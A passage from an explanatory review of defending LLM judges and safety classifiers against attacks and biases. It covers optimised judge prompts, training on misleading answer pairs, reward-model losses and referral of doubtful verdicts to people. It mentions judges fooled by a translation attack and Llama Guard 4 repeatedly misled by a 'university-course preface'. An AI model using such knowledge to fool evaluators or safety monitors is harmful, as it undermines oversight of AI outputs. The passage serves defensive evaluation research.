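The search changed one part of the Arena-Hard prompt at a time, such as the judge's role or the criteria, and kept the version that best resisted this attack. It used only OpenChat and Chinese–English translation, but the resulting prompt also worked on other language pairs and against two other attacks. Mistral's figure fell from 96.25% to 14.17%.

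OpenChat did worse with the new prompt than with Arena-Hard, so the paper is wrong to claim that the new prompt is consistently better. Mistral still failed 38.3% of the time against the combined attack.

The optimised prompt has the judge make its own translation of the text before comparing the answers. That step can't explain the improvement, because Arena-Hard includes it too. Li and colleagues don't report how often the judges were right without an attack, so it is unknown whether the prompt makes them less accurate on ordinary items. An operator would have to repeat the search for each judge, and an attacker who obtained the final prompt could search for text that defeats it.

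### Training on misleading pairs

Training can address a bias in the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* created pairs of answers in which the worse one had a tempting feature, such as a confident tone, attractive formatting or an invented authority, and trained Qwen 2.5 7B to choose the better one. The model first learned from a small set of explanations written by GPT-4o. It then generated several judgments per pair and received a point for each correct one.

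A second group trained in the same way on ordinary pairs, which shows how much the misleading ones contributed.

| Training | Flip rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Including misleading pairs | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |

Ordinary training lowered the flip rate by 6.2 points, and adding the misleading pairs lowered it by another 9.9. Compared with ordinary training, adding these pairs reduced accuracy on four general benchmarks by up to 3.7 points. Using as many misleading pairs as ordinary ones, instead of one for every four, didn't lower the flip rate further but reduced accuracy on one of the benchmarks by another 7.5 points.

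The same idea works for reward models. Let s⁺ be the score of the better answer, s⁻ that of an ordinary worse answer and s̃ that of a misleading one. With one misleading answer, the training loss is

−log[e<sup>2s⁺</sup> / (e<sup>2s⁺</sup> + e<sup>2s⁻</sup> + e<sup>2s̃</sup>)].

If the scores are 2, 1 and 2, the loss is 0.76. Lowering the misleading answer's score from 2 to 1 reduces the loss to 0.24, so training pushes that score down. Adding misleading answers to the training data reduced a Qwen reward model's flip rate from 30.4% to 12.2%. With an older loss function, adding them reduced it from 33.3% to 14.4%, so the data mattered much more than the loss function.

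The last row of the table shows that the trained judge was 5.3 points more accurate on biased pairs than on the originals. This is a warning sign, because removing a bias should make the two accuracies about equal. Two trained reward models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 5.0 and 6.5 points.

For most types of bias, the tempting feature appeared on the worse answer in both training and testing. The judges may therefore have learned that confident or well-formatted answers are usually wrong, which would also be a bias. A fair test would put the same features on the better answer in half the pairs.

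The training also used the same 12 types of bias as the test, and nobody searched for other types that fool the trained judges. Training a model as a judge doesn't guarantee stability. In the same study, two older specialised judges, Auto-J and Prometheus, had flip rates of 38.5% and 42.4%, compared with 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, however, found that most specialised judges were more consistent after training, so the choice of training data seems to matter a lot.

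### Sending doubtful verdicts to a person

With referral, the evaluator tries to identify cases where the judge is unstable and escalates them. Signs of instability include verdicts that change with the presentation order, the wording or the model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a referral rule that accepts confident verdicts and escalates the rest. It fixed the rule and the range of thresholds before the test results were examined, so the rule could not be chosen to fit them.

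If people perfectly judged the half of the LLMBar pairs that Ba and colleagues' risk score rates as riskier, the overall error rate would fall from 37.1% to 11.9%. With a random half, it would fall to 18.6%, so choosing pairs by the score would lower the error rate by almost 7 percentage points more. The real benefit would be smaller, because people make mistakes and judging half the items by hand is expensive.

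Referring uncertain cases to people does not catch the judge's confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4 repeated nearly all its mistakes about replies with the university-course preface, so a check for disagreement between readings would have missed them. People should therefore also review a random sample of accepted verdicts.
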